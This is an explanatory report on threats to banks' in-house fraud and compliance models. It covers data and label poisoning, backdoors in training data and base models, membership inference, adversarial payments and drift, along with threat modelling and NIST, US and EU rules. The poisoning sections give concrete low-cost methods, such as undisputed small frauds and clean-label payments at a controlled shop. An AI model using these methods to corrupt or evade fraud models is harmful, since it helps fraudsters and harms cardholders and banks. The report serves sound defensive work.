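# Security threats to in-house fraud and compliance models: poisoning, privacy attacks, adversarial inputs and drift

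## In-house fraud and compliance models and the ways they can be attacked

A fraud model estimates from past cases how likely a new payment, insurance claim or account application is to be fraudulent. A compliance model helps a firm follow the rules that apply to it, by sorting alerts about possible money laundering or comparing a document with a law or an internal policy. Banks, insurers and payment firms buy some of these models and build others. An in-house model is one that an enterprise trains on its own data, either from scratch or by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means further training another party's base model on a smaller, task-specific dataset.

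Building in house is common, though the counts are rough. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that 75% of firms already used AI and that a third of use cases came from third parties. These figures cover all uses of AI, not only fraud.

An in-house fraud or compliance model learns from data, much of which comes from outsiders. An attacker can corrupt the training records so that the model learns the wrong patterns (poisoning). An attacker can also use the model's outputs to work out whose records it was trained on (membership inference) or what those records contained (model inversion). A fraudster can design a payment so that even a sound model misjudges it (an adversarial input). Conditions can also change after deployment until the model no longer fits them (drift).

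### What the models are

Card-fraud scoring typically uses boosted decision trees with a layer of hand-written rules, as Tan, Ma and Zhang noted in *SR-Fraud* (2026), a study of payment data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on one row of a table, such as whether the amount is above $400 or the card was used abroad within the hour. Boosting fits each new small tree to the errors left by the earlier ones and sums their outputs into a score. The trees score each row separately, so they miss patterns that unfold over several payments unless engineers first add that information to the row, for instance as a count of the card's payments in the past ten minutes.

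A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, can take the raw sequence of transactions instead. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti et al., 2025) describes how the digital bank Nubank built nuFormer this way. The bank turns each transaction into a short string of tokens (the sign and size of the amount, the date, the words of the description) and trains the network to predict the next token in a customer's history. It then trains the network further, together with 291 ordinary table columns, to predict who will default on a loan, so nuFormer is a credit model rather than a fraud model. The model replaced a boosted-tree model for every customer in one market, more than 100 million people, and runs as a daily batch job.

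Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained Visa's TREASURE model on about six billion transactions to flag abnormal card behaviour and, as a second use, to recommend merchants. They report a 111% improvement over Visa's deployed system, but this comes from offline tests on an in-house metric whose details they keep confidential. They say they were still working toward production deployment. *TransactionGPT* (2025) reports a 22% relative gain for another Visa model over the production model on an anomaly-detection metric.

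The best live evidence for using a transformer against card fraud comes from the payments company Ant International. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned real transactions to the new model or to one of two models already in production, a boosted-tree model and an older neural network. From August to mid-October 2026, each model decided which payments to stop. Weighted for transaction dates, the value of chargebacks (payments that a cardholder's bank reverses after a dispute) was about 26% lower under the new model than under the boosted-tree model. The company was reporting on its own product and withheld the detailed architecture, but random assignment on live traffic is a stronger design than any offline comparison.

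A tabular foundation model classifies a new row using a table of labelled past cases that the bank supplies with it. The model is not trained on the bank's data, and its weights do not change. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review and benchmark comparison rather than an account of a live system, reports that the stated capacity of the TabPFN family of such models grew from 1,000 example rows in the first version to a million in TabPFN-3. Anyone who can edit the example table can immediately change how the model classifies new rows, without a retraining run that someone might review.

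Language models are used where the material is text. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) lists uses including extracting risk factors, summarising case evidence and drafting narratives for analysts, though its own experiments use public synthetic data. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes a research framework for deciding which money-laundering alerts deserve an investigator's time. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank that checks corporate loan applications against the bank's lending policy.

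Two groups fine-tuned models for compliance or fraud work. In *ComplianceNLP*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger one that they had fine-tuned on regulatory text. They used the smaller model to find gaps between new regulations and a firm's internal policies, and it processed 9,847 regulatory updates in a four-month parallel run at one unnamed financial institution. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter language model to make fraud decisions and tested it only by replaying nine weeks of past transactions. Banks publish little about the models they run, so their use of fine-tuned models may well be further along than published work shows.

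### From payment to retraining

When a customer pays by card, the bank's risk system assembles features such as the amount, the merchant, how the card behaved over the past day, and whether the device is new. A model turns these features into a score. If the score is above a threshold, the bank blocks the payment, requests extra verification, or puts the payment in an analyst's queue. At Ant the whole process must finish within 250 milliseconds, so nobody reviews the payment in that time. Fetching the histories takes 50 to 60 milliseconds and the model service takes about 47 on average, according to Han and colleagues.

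The true answer, or label, comes later, when a cardholder disputes the charge or an analyst closes the case. The bank joins the label to the features, adds the row to its training set and eventually trains a new model. The features have to be the ones that existed at the moment of decision, which is hard to ensure because transaction records change as payments settle or reverse. Braithwaite and colleagues found that when customers prepaid "buy now, pay later" purchases, the timestamps of older transactions changed, and later information leaked into earlier records. Nubank now compares current records with historical snapshots to catch such changes, a check that would also expose some kinds of deliberate tampering.

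Label delay is the time between a model's decision and the confirmed outcome. Tan and colleagues approximate it for payments with a lag of two weekly cycles; at Nubank, default labels take six months. During that time, the model cannot be trained on the outcomes of new patterns. In the Coinbase data, confirmed frauds ran between 38 and 90 a week for seven weeks, then jumped to 235 in the eighth, 206 of them from one coordinated burst of low-value payments. Periodic retraining raised a boosted-tree model's recall on the burst by only about 9 percentage points compared with the same model without retraining, because even the latest retrained version predated the pattern.

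The model's decisions also affect the labels used to train later models, which creates a feedback loop. When the model allows a payment, the bank eventually learns whether it was fraudulent from a chargeback or the lack of one. A blocked payment never settles, so it can't lead to a chargeback, and the bank never learns whether the block was right unless an analyst or the customer clears the payment. Ant's test avoided this loop for eight weeks, from June to the start of August, when all three models scored traffic without intervening. Recall figures from such a period are more trustworthy than those from a system that is blocking payments.

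### Precision, recall and the base rate

A hypothetical bank handles 10 million card payments a month, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. Its model flags 50,000 payments, including 8,000 of the fraudulent ones.

| Invented bank, one month | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 42,000 | 50,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 9,948,000 | 9,950,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

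Recall is the share of all frauds that the model flags, here 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be fraud, here 8,000 out of 50,000, or 16%. The average fraud at this bank is $120, so the 2,000 missed ones cost about $240,000 a month, and each percentage point of recall is worth $12,000 a month.

Precision is only 16% because the base rate, the share of payments that are fraudulent, is just 0.1%. The model wrongly flags only 0.42% of legitimate payments, but there are 999 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one, so false alarms outnumber the frauds it catches by more than five to one. Accuracy is a useless measure at this base rate, because a model that flagged nothing would be right about 99.9% of payments, while the invented model is right about 99.56%.

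Precision figures from different papers also can't be compared directly when the base rates of fraud differ. Tan and colleagues kept every confirmed fraud in their test sample but only some of the legitimate payments, which raised the fraud rate to 5.04%. This is a sensible way to get enough frauds to study, and they make no claim about production rates. If recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the invented bank's model would have a precision of about 91% on a sample with that mix.

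The 80% recall assumed for the invented bank is optimistic. Ant's models, like the bank's, can intervene on only 0.5% of payments. In the eight weeks without blocking, Ant's new transformer caught 29.79% of risky transactions within that limit, compared with 16.52% for the older neural network and 7.39% for the boosted trees. Han and colleagues report 83.22% for their transformer at the same 0.5% limit, but on a synthetic card dataset from IBM. Recall on public synthetic data is therefore a poor guide to recall on real payments. At 30% recall, the invented bank's 50,000 flags would include 3,000 frauds, and precision would drop to 6%.

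The same table shows how large the feedback loop's effect can be. If the bank blocks every payment it flags and records every block as a fraud, its next training set will include 42,000 false fraud labels and 8,000 true ones. If it discards the blocked payments instead, the only frauds left to learn from are the 2,000 that the current model missed, and the next model may fail to detect patterns that the current one detects well. Either choice can do damage without an attacker, and an attacker could exploit either one.

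### NIST's classification of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025, provides a common vocabulary for such attacks. It separates predictive AI, such as a model that assigns a class or a number, from generative AI, and sorts attacks on predictive systems mainly by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

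An attacker may aim to break a model's availability, integrity or privacy. An availability attack disrupts other people's timely and reliable use of the system. At a bank, an attacker might provoke so many false alarms that staff switch the model off, or send inputs that slow its answers past the 250-millisecond limit. An integrity attack makes the model produce the output the attacker wants, usually an approval. A privacy attack extracts restricted information about the training data or the model.

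An attacker's capabilities are what they can control or access. NIST lists control of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, and the inputs at the time of use (which it calls "testing data"). It also lists query access, which means submitting inputs and receiving the model's predictions. The sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction in which the attacker can insert training records but cannot choose their labels.

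Laboratory studies treat these capabilities as separate, but in card fraud one person with a few accounts has a weak form of several at once. The attacker chooses the details of each payment, which the model takes as input, and the approval or decline reveals part of the model's output. After the label delay, the payment becomes a training example, and an attacker who owns the account can influence its label by choosing whether to dispute the charge. Vassilev and colleagues identify backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden rule during training and activate it later with a trigger, as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs. Routine retraining gives anyone who can make a payment a little control over both.

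Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the training data, architecture and training settings, as a data scientist inside the bank might. A black-box attacker can at most submit queries. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. A common version assumes that the attacker knows which features the system computes, as a former employee or software supplier could, and NIST names finance among the fields where that assumption matters. White-box tests are worth running even if no outsider could have such full knowledge, because they measure the worst case.

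| Threat | Stage | Goal | Usual capability | NIST index entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | Control of training data, model or source code | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024) |
| Adversarial input | Deployment | Integrity | Control of inputs, often with query access | Evasion (.022), black-box evasion (.025) |
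| Membership inference | Deployment | Privacy | Query access | Membership inference (.033) |
| Model inversion | Deployment | Privacy | Query access, sometimes the weights | Reconstruction (.032) |

The index in the NIST publication by Vassilev and colleagues has no separate entry for "model inversion". The nearest matches are data reconstruction (inferring the content or features of training data) and attribute inference (inferring a sensitive attribute of a training record). Anyone who copies the index's identifiers into a risk register should check for a revision, because NIST's landing page for the publication has carried a notice since June 2025 about an error on page x, which contains most of the index.

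Both halves of the taxonomy apply to a fine-tuned language model. The generative half adds prompt injection, in which text the model processes, such as a loan application, contains instructions aimed at the model.

### Why drift belongs in the same threat model

The table has no row for drift because NIST's taxonomy covers attacks and deliberately excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. That is a reasonable boundary for a catalogue of attacks, and many banks divide responsibility the same way, assigning attacks to the security team and ageing models to the people who built them. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, instead lists data drift alongside the data supply chain and poisoned data as the three significant areas of data security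 risk. It places drift at the stages where a system is in use.

The second approach is better for a fraud model, mostly because different causes produce the same symptoms. Suppose recall at the invented bank falls from 80% to 70%. Each month, the bank misses 1,000 more frauds and losses rise by $120,000, whether customers have changed how they shop, a gang has found a blind spot, or someone has poisoned the last training set. A team that watches for only one of these causes will tend to attribute the drop to it.

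These causes also overlap. Fraudsters adapt to whatever the bank deploys, so some of the drift in fraud data comes from people probing the model. No clean test separates this drift from changes that would have happened anyway. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain quickly on the most recent data, but if an attacker has tampered with that data, retraining builds the attack into the model.

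## Drawing up the threat model and finding the rules that apply

A threat model is a written list of the ways someone could make a system fail, with the access each requires, the damage it would do and the person who has to check for it. The team first lists the models and their data sources, then draws how the data moves, marks who can change or query each point, lists the attackers, ranks the threats, and gives each threat an owner and a test. For a fraud model, the early steps take most of the effort because so much of the data comes from outside the bank.

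### Inventory and data flow

The inventory needs to list every model in use or in development, along with the decision it feeds, its type, the publisher of any base model, and every source of training data. The type matters because American and European rules treat different types of model differently. The invented bank's inventory has three entries: a boosted-tree model that scores card payments, a tabular foundation model that scores applications from new merchants, and a fine-tuned language model that checks loan applications against the bank's lending policy.

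A large bank probably keeps such a list already. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a comprehensive inventory as common industry practice. But an inventory built for model validation may not record who can edit the data, and it may omit things a validator wouldn't call a model. The tabular foundation model's table of example rows needs its own entry, since editing it immediately changes the model's answers. A device-reputation score bought from a vendor also needs an entry, since it usually comes from a model the bank can't inspect.

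The data-flow diagram for card payments has a fast path, from the payment to the decision, and a slow path, from the decision to the next model. Engineers usually know the fast path well because customers notice when it breaks. On the slow path, a dispute arrives through the card network or an analyst closes a case, one automated job writes the result to the label store, another joins labels to features, a third trains the new model, and someone copies the model file into production. The diagram should show the slow path in at least as much detail as the fast one because poisoned labels travel along it.

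At every point on the diagram, the team writes down who can read the data, who can change it and who can query the model. This includes indirect access, such as a cardholder's ability to create a fraud label by disputing a payment. At the invented bank, the team finds 14 employees and three automated jobs that can change a label after an analyst has closed the case. The label store keeps only the latest value, so nobody could later prove that a label had changed.

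### What each attacker can reach

The next table gives typical access for six kinds of attacker. A real bank would fill it in from its own diagram.

| Attacker | Can read | Can write | Can query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Approvals and declines on their own or stolen cards | Payment details, device data, disputes on accounts they own | Yes, one payment at a time |
| Colluding merchant | Outcomes and chargebacks at their own shop | Amounts, descriptions, refunds, evidence in disputes | Yes, with cooperating cardholders |
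| Insider analyst | Case files, scores, often the reasons for a score | Case outcomes, and so labels | Often, through the investigation screen |
| Data vendor | Whatever the bank sends for matching | Every value it supplies, for all customers | Usually not |
| Base-model publisher | Nothing of the bank's, unless it also hosts the model | Weights and loading code, before the bank receives them | Only if it hosts the model |
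| Legitimate API user | Scores returned for its own requests | Inputs, and labels if it reports outcomes | Yes, in volume |

Merchants can influence the training labels, which is easy to overlook. A merchant who quickly refunds a purchase made with a stolen card may avoid the chargeback, and the payment can enter the training set as legitimate. Because the merchant loses the money each time, this attack makes sense only with small payments that train the model to treat a pattern as legitimate before larger payments follow.

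An API user is a business, such as a smaller payment firm, that sends transactions to the bank's model for scoring. It would not normally look suspicious, and if it receives exact scores, it can learn far more about the model from a thousand queries than a fraudster can from a thousand approvals and declines. The publisher and the vendor may be honest, but anyone who takes over their accounts gets their access, and a corrupted feed from a vendor reaches all its clients at once.

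Attackers can also work together. A fraudster who bribes an analyst controls both the payment and its label, which is enough to attempt a backdoor. The team should therefore go through the table again and consider pairs of attackers, at least those who could plausibly meet.

### How often such attacks come to light

To rank the threats, the bank needs to estimate how likely each one is, but public evidence is limited. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations, 25 of which lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Interviewees most often named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, but their answers reflected worry rather than experience of attacks.

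In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about the attacks they had encountered and those they feared. They found no organisational characteristic that predicted whether an organisation had faced an attack. For a later study, *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse and other colleagues combined incidents from published reports with ones they had collected themselves, for a total of only 32. Many resulted from neglect of ordinary security and privacy practices.

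Newer figures are larger but harder to apply to fraud models. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) found that 13% of the organisations it studied had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM studied only organisations that had had a data breach, so 13% isn't a rate for all firms. The figure also covers all kinds of AI. IBM sells security services.

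MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies of how individual attacks were carried out. In two of these cases, the attackers altered the input to an identity check at the time of use. Two people in China fed manipulated video to a facial-recognition check, got into a local tax system and collected $77 million with fake invoices. A man in California got past the automated identity checks of the company ID.me, filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million.

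ATLAS also has a case closer to poisoning. Researchers at the security firm McAfee noticed a surge in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to someone who had uploaded many mutated copies of the same file to a platform where security companies get samples. Some of the copies didn't run, but detectors still assigned them to the family. MITRE labels some case studies as exercises by researchers and others as real incidents, and counting both together would overstate how often criminals attack models.

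### The dispute over realistic attackers

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) use evidence of this sort in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* to argue that actual attackers use simple tactics instead of the gradients that many laboratory attacks depend on. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would move a model's score. The simple tactics included blurring or cropping logos on phishing pages that got past a commercial detector. Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that a deployed model is one part of a larger system with other checks, and they want threat models to include what an attack costs the attacker.

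Card fraud seems to fit this argument well. The burst of fraud in the Coinbase data consisted of many low-value payments, and nothing about it suggests that the fraudsters needed mathematics. A boosted-tree model has no useful gradient anyway, because its score changes in steps. A fraudster with a few hundred stolen card numbers can learn what works by trying them.

But all this evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed. When a fraudster gets a payment past the model, a cardholder eventually complains. Successful poisoning makes the model slightly worse, which a bank may attribute to drift. Membership inference uses ordinary queries and causes no loss that would appear in the bank's accounts. A lack of documented cases is therefore much weaker evidence about poisoning and privacy attacks than about adversarial inputs.

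A lack of reported attacks is compatible with many hidden attacks or with none, so the possibility of hidden attacks can't justify a high estimate of the threat on its own. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2024), a survey of 271 practitioners, found that every threat model studied applied somewhere in practice, but that researchers often assumed attackers had information that is rarely available to them.

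It seems best to use different evidence for different threats. Incident records are a fair guide to attacks whose victims complain. For other attacks, the bank can ask whether someone in the attacker table could carry them out with their existing access, and whether they would profit. A bribed analyst who closes cases wrongly easily meets both conditions and needs no technical skill. An attack that requires the model's weights and weeks of optimisation usually does not meet them. This can change, and AI agents that write attack code have probably made attacks easier and cheaper since 2022, though it is unclear by how much in fraud.

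### Ranking the threats and assigning them

If recall at the invented bank falls from 80% to 60%, the bank misses 2,000 more frauds and loses an extra $240,000 each month. To compare threats, the bank multiplies the monthly loss by the number of months before it corrects the problem, and then by the chance that the event happens in a given year. All the figures below are invented.

| Threat to the card model | Loss per month | Months before correction | Chance in a year | Expected yearly loss |
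|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters shape payments to pass; recall falls to 60% | $240,000 | 2 | 90% | $432,000 |
| Customers' habits change; recall falls to 70% | $120,000 | 3 | 80% | $288,000 |
| Accounts and merchants feed in false labels; recall falls to 75% | $60,000 | 6 | 20% | $72,000 |
| An API user extracts customer data | $2,000,000 once | n/a | 2% | $40,000 |
| An analyst plants a backdoor; 300 extra frauds pass each month | $36,000 | 12 | 5% | $21,600 |

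The figures in the last column are rough because the chances are guesses, but they help identify which assumptions decide the order. The backdoor comes last only because the table values each fraud at the bank's average of $120. A gang that knew its payments would pass would send bigger ones. At $1,200 each, the expected loss would be $216,000, which would move the backdoor to third place. The backdoor would also be hard to notice, because 300 extra frauds a month, all missed, would lower recall only from 80% to about 78%.

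Each model needs its own ranking of threats. For the language model that checks loan applications, a backdoor in the base model might matter more than anything in this table. One wrongly approved $500,000 loan that defaults would cost more than two months of the table's worst fall in recall. The $2 million estimate for a leak is even rougher than the other numbers, because most of the harm would fall on customers rather than the bank.

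The owner of a threat should be a named person with the authority to stop a release, and the test should be one that the system can fail. The invented bank starts with these:

| Threat | Owner | Test | Counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Head of fraud strategy | Testers alter known frauds and send them through a copy of the full system, rules included | Recall on altered frauds more than 10 points below recall on the originals |
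| Drift | Lead developer of the card model | Recompute recall each week as labels arrive | Recall below 75% two weeks running |
| False labels | Head of case operations | A second analyst reviews 200 closed cases a month without seeing the first decision | More than six disagreements |
| Data extraction | Privacy officer | Membership-inference test before each release | Success above a limit set in advance |
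| Insider backdoor | Head of security engineering | Change 50 labels in a test copy of the label store | No alert within a day |

The bank would fail the insider test today because its label store keeps no history. Finding this gap took an afternoon, and an ordinary change log would fix it without any tools specific to machine learning.

### NIST's control overlay for predictive AI

After ranking its threats, a bank has to choose safeguards, and NIST is preparing a list for systems of this kind. The list is an overlay, which selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and adds instructions for one type of system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of the overlay for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI. The outline assumes that the organisation has already put in place the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems,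 and it covers the additional risks from models.

NIST divides the life of a model into training, deployment and maintenance, and marks some controls, including least privilege (AC-06), as continuous. For least privilege, NIST suggests giving training pipelines, scoring services and monitoring agents separate identities, each limited to particular datasets and model files. The invented bank's three automated jobs would each lose some access. CM-04 extends the usual review of system changes to data pipelines and machine-learning libraries, because a small configuration change can noticeably alter a model's behaviour. The outline also includes SC-07(10), a control against exfiltration that also covers training data leaked through normal use of the model.

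NIST lists threat modelling as control SA-11(02) and links it to data poisoning, evasion and supply-chain attacks. The control isn't part of the moderate baseline, so a bank can meet the baseline without drawing up a threat model. NIST assigns the control to training and deployment but not to maintenance. That is too narrow for a fraud model, because every routine retraining takes in data that outsiders have influenced. The bank should revisit its threat model whenever it adds a data source or changes how it produces labels.

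One of the outline's two use cases predicts equipment failures from sensor data. The other screens job applicants' résumés and updates the model after interviews and hires. Neither concerns fraud, but the recruitment case is the closer match because outsiders write the inputs and the employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, much as a bank rarely learns whether a blocked payment was honest.

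NIST planned to publish a full draft by the end of June 2026, the third quarter of its fiscal year, and to finish the series in 2027. On October 20, 2026, it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order of September 29 required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". In early December, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed nothing newer than the January outline. A bank can borrow from the outline, but NIST describes the outline's list of controls as incomplete, and an auditor can't yet require anyone to follow it.

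### US guidance depends on the type of model

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the three main federal bank regulators, replaced their guidance on model risk on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, and the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaced SR 11-7, from 2011, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), points out that the regulators put nothing specific in place of the 2021 statement, so models that flag money laundering now fall under the general text.

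The guidance isn't enforceable. The regulators state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The invented bank's boosted trees fit that definition, but the hand-written rules that a fraudster must also get past mostly don't.

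For models within scope, the Federal Reserve recommends oversight in proportion to materiality, which combines how much business depends on a model with the model's purpose. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements, as many compliance models do, generally count as higher risk. The guidance also recommends assessing risk across models that share data, which is directly relevant to poisoning because one corrupted label store may feed several models. The guidance attributes a model's inherent risk to factors such as complexity, assumptions and input quality, so a bank that wants its validators to consider attackers will have to write that into its own policy.

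A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic systems take actions, such as releasing a payment, rather than only producing an answer. The invented bank's language model is therefore outside the guidance, and the Federal Reserve leaves the bank to work out suitable controls under its wider risk management. The footnote doesn't make clear whether the exclusion covers models like nuFormer, which Nubank trains like a generative model but uses to produce a score. It is safer to treat anything that outputs a risk score as within scope, since the guidance's definition of a model is based on quantitative estimates.

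The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The accompanying framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026) covers fraud detection, but the OCC describes it as "more applicable to generative and agentic SI". The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

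The OCC framework's cybersecurity concerns include prompt injection, data and model poisoning, model extraction and leakage of sensitive information, according to an article in the National Law Review. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, also in the National Law Review, reports that the OCC encourages testing with adversarial inputs and doubts that conventional validation is enough for systems that change often or depend on another company's base model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), lists systems that release fraud holds among the uses likely to get closer attention. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, but it is still useful for a bank to know what its examiner may ask.

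### The EU AI Act and its exception for fraud detection

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closer than any of the American texts to imposing a legal duty to defend against the attacks in this threat model. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Systems that keep learning after deployment must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs shape later inputs.

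This duty doesn't apply to most fraud models. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". It also covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but has no entry for detecting false claims. Its law-enforcement entries cover public authorities and those acting for them, so they don't obviously apply to a bank that sorts its own money-laundering alerts.

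Whether the exception applies depends on how the model is used. If the invented bank also used its card-fraud score to decide on personal loans, it could hardly rely on the exception for that second use. The language model's risk classification also depends on its use. It may be high-risk when it helps judge an individual's loan application, but a company's application doesn't concern a natural person's creditworthiness.

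| Use at the invented bank | SR 26-2 / Bulletin 2026-13 | Bulletin 2026-54 | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees score card payments | Within scope | Less applicable | No |
| Tabular foundation model scores new merchants | Probably within scope | Less applicable | Not if the merchants are companies |
| Language model checks company loans | Excluded | Applicable | No |
| Language model helps assess personal loans | Excluded | Applicable | Probably |
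| Card-fraud score reused for personal loans | Within scope | Less applicable | Probably |

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already in use by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing boosted trees with a transformer would probably count as such a change, but routine retraining on new data probably wouldn't. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on May 19, 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), and a bank with a borderline use should check them before deciding whether that use is high-risk.

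A fraud model outside Annex III must still comply with other EU law. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and payment firms to manage risks to their information systems, which include fraud models.

### When a trained model counts as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers the customer records used in training. It may also cover the finished model, depending on whether someone could extract personal data from it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and told regulators to judge each case separately.

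A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The attacker table is a good starting point, because an API user who receives exact scores has better means than a cardholder who sees only declines.

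The Board expects evidence that a model is anonymous. A regulator may examine the model's resistance to membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction, as well as the choice of training data, privacy measures during training, and documentation. A bank that calls its fraud model anonymous without testing its resistance to these attacks has little evidence to give a regulator. If the model isn't anonymous, the bank needs a legal basis for storing it and for sharing it with a vendor, as it would for a customer file. The tabular foundation model is a simpler case because its example table consists of past applications. If those applications identify people, the table is personal data regardless of the model's test results.

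## How training data and base models are poisoned

An attacker could poison the invented bank's three models by five routes.

| Route | Access needed | Likely effect | Model exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Power to dispute payments, leave fraud undisputed, or close cases | One kind of fraud starts to pass, or honest payments get blocked | Card model |
| Training rows | Write access to the training table, or many payments that later enter it | A backdoor | Card model |
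| Context examples | Write access to the example table, or past applications that enter it | A wrong answer for a chosen applicant, from the next prediction on | Merchant model |
| Fine-tuning text | Power to write or edit past loan assessments | A phrase that changes the model's answer | Loan-checking model |
| Downloaded weights | Control of the publisher's account or of its training data | A backdoor, or malicious code that runs when the file loads | Loan-checking model and merchant model |

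### Targeted, availability, backdoor and clean-label poisoning

An availability attack makes the model worse for everyone. A targeted attack changes the model's answer only for inputs the attacker picked in advance, such as one company's application. A backdoor changes the answer for inputs that carry a trigger, so the attacker can decide later which payments to put it in.

Clean-label poisoning is a method that an attacker can use for any of these goals. The attacker adds or alters rows but keeps every label correct, so an analyst who rechecks the labels finds nothing wrong. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, classify attacks separately by goal and by whether the attacker alters labels, inputs or both. Most backdoor attacks alter both.

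Most of the clean-label attacks in their survey optimise the inputs, but a cruder version in card payments may need no mathematics. A gang can pay with its own cards at a shop it controls, following the pattern it plans to use later with stolen cards. These payments defraud nobody, so "legitimate" is the right label, and the gang gets the money back, minus fees. At an assumed fee of 3%, 1,000 payments of $20 would cost the gang $600.

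### How disputes poison the labels

Fraud that nobody disputes enters the training set labelled as legitimate. This happens even when nobody is trying to poison the model, because some cardholders never notice a $9 charge. An attacker can add more of these mislabelled examples, and concentrate them in one part of the data, by keeping amounts small, refunding victims before they complain, or using accounts opened under false identities, whose "owners" will never dispute anything.

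The invented bank's yearly training set has 120 million rows, including 120,000 frauds. Suppose 1,000 of those frauds are mislabeled. They make up 0.0008% of the rows and 0.8% of the frauds, and if they were scattered evenly, the bank would probably never notice any effect. Now suppose they all fall in one sparsely populated region, such as gift-card purchases under $30 made at night from newly registered devices, which has 4,000 honest payments and 1,050 frauds a year.

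| Invented region, one year | Stored as fraud | Stored as legitimate | Apparent fraud share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels correct | 1,050 | 4,000 | 20.8% |
| 1,000 frauds undisputed | 50 | 5,000 | 1.0% |

A boosted-tree model splits the rows into small groups and scores each group largely by its share of frauds. If the bank flags payments with an estimated fraud risk above 5%, it will flag payments in this region when the model is trained on the correct labels but let them through when it is trained on the poisoned ones. The other 119,994,950 rows do little to prevent this because they describe other kinds of payment.

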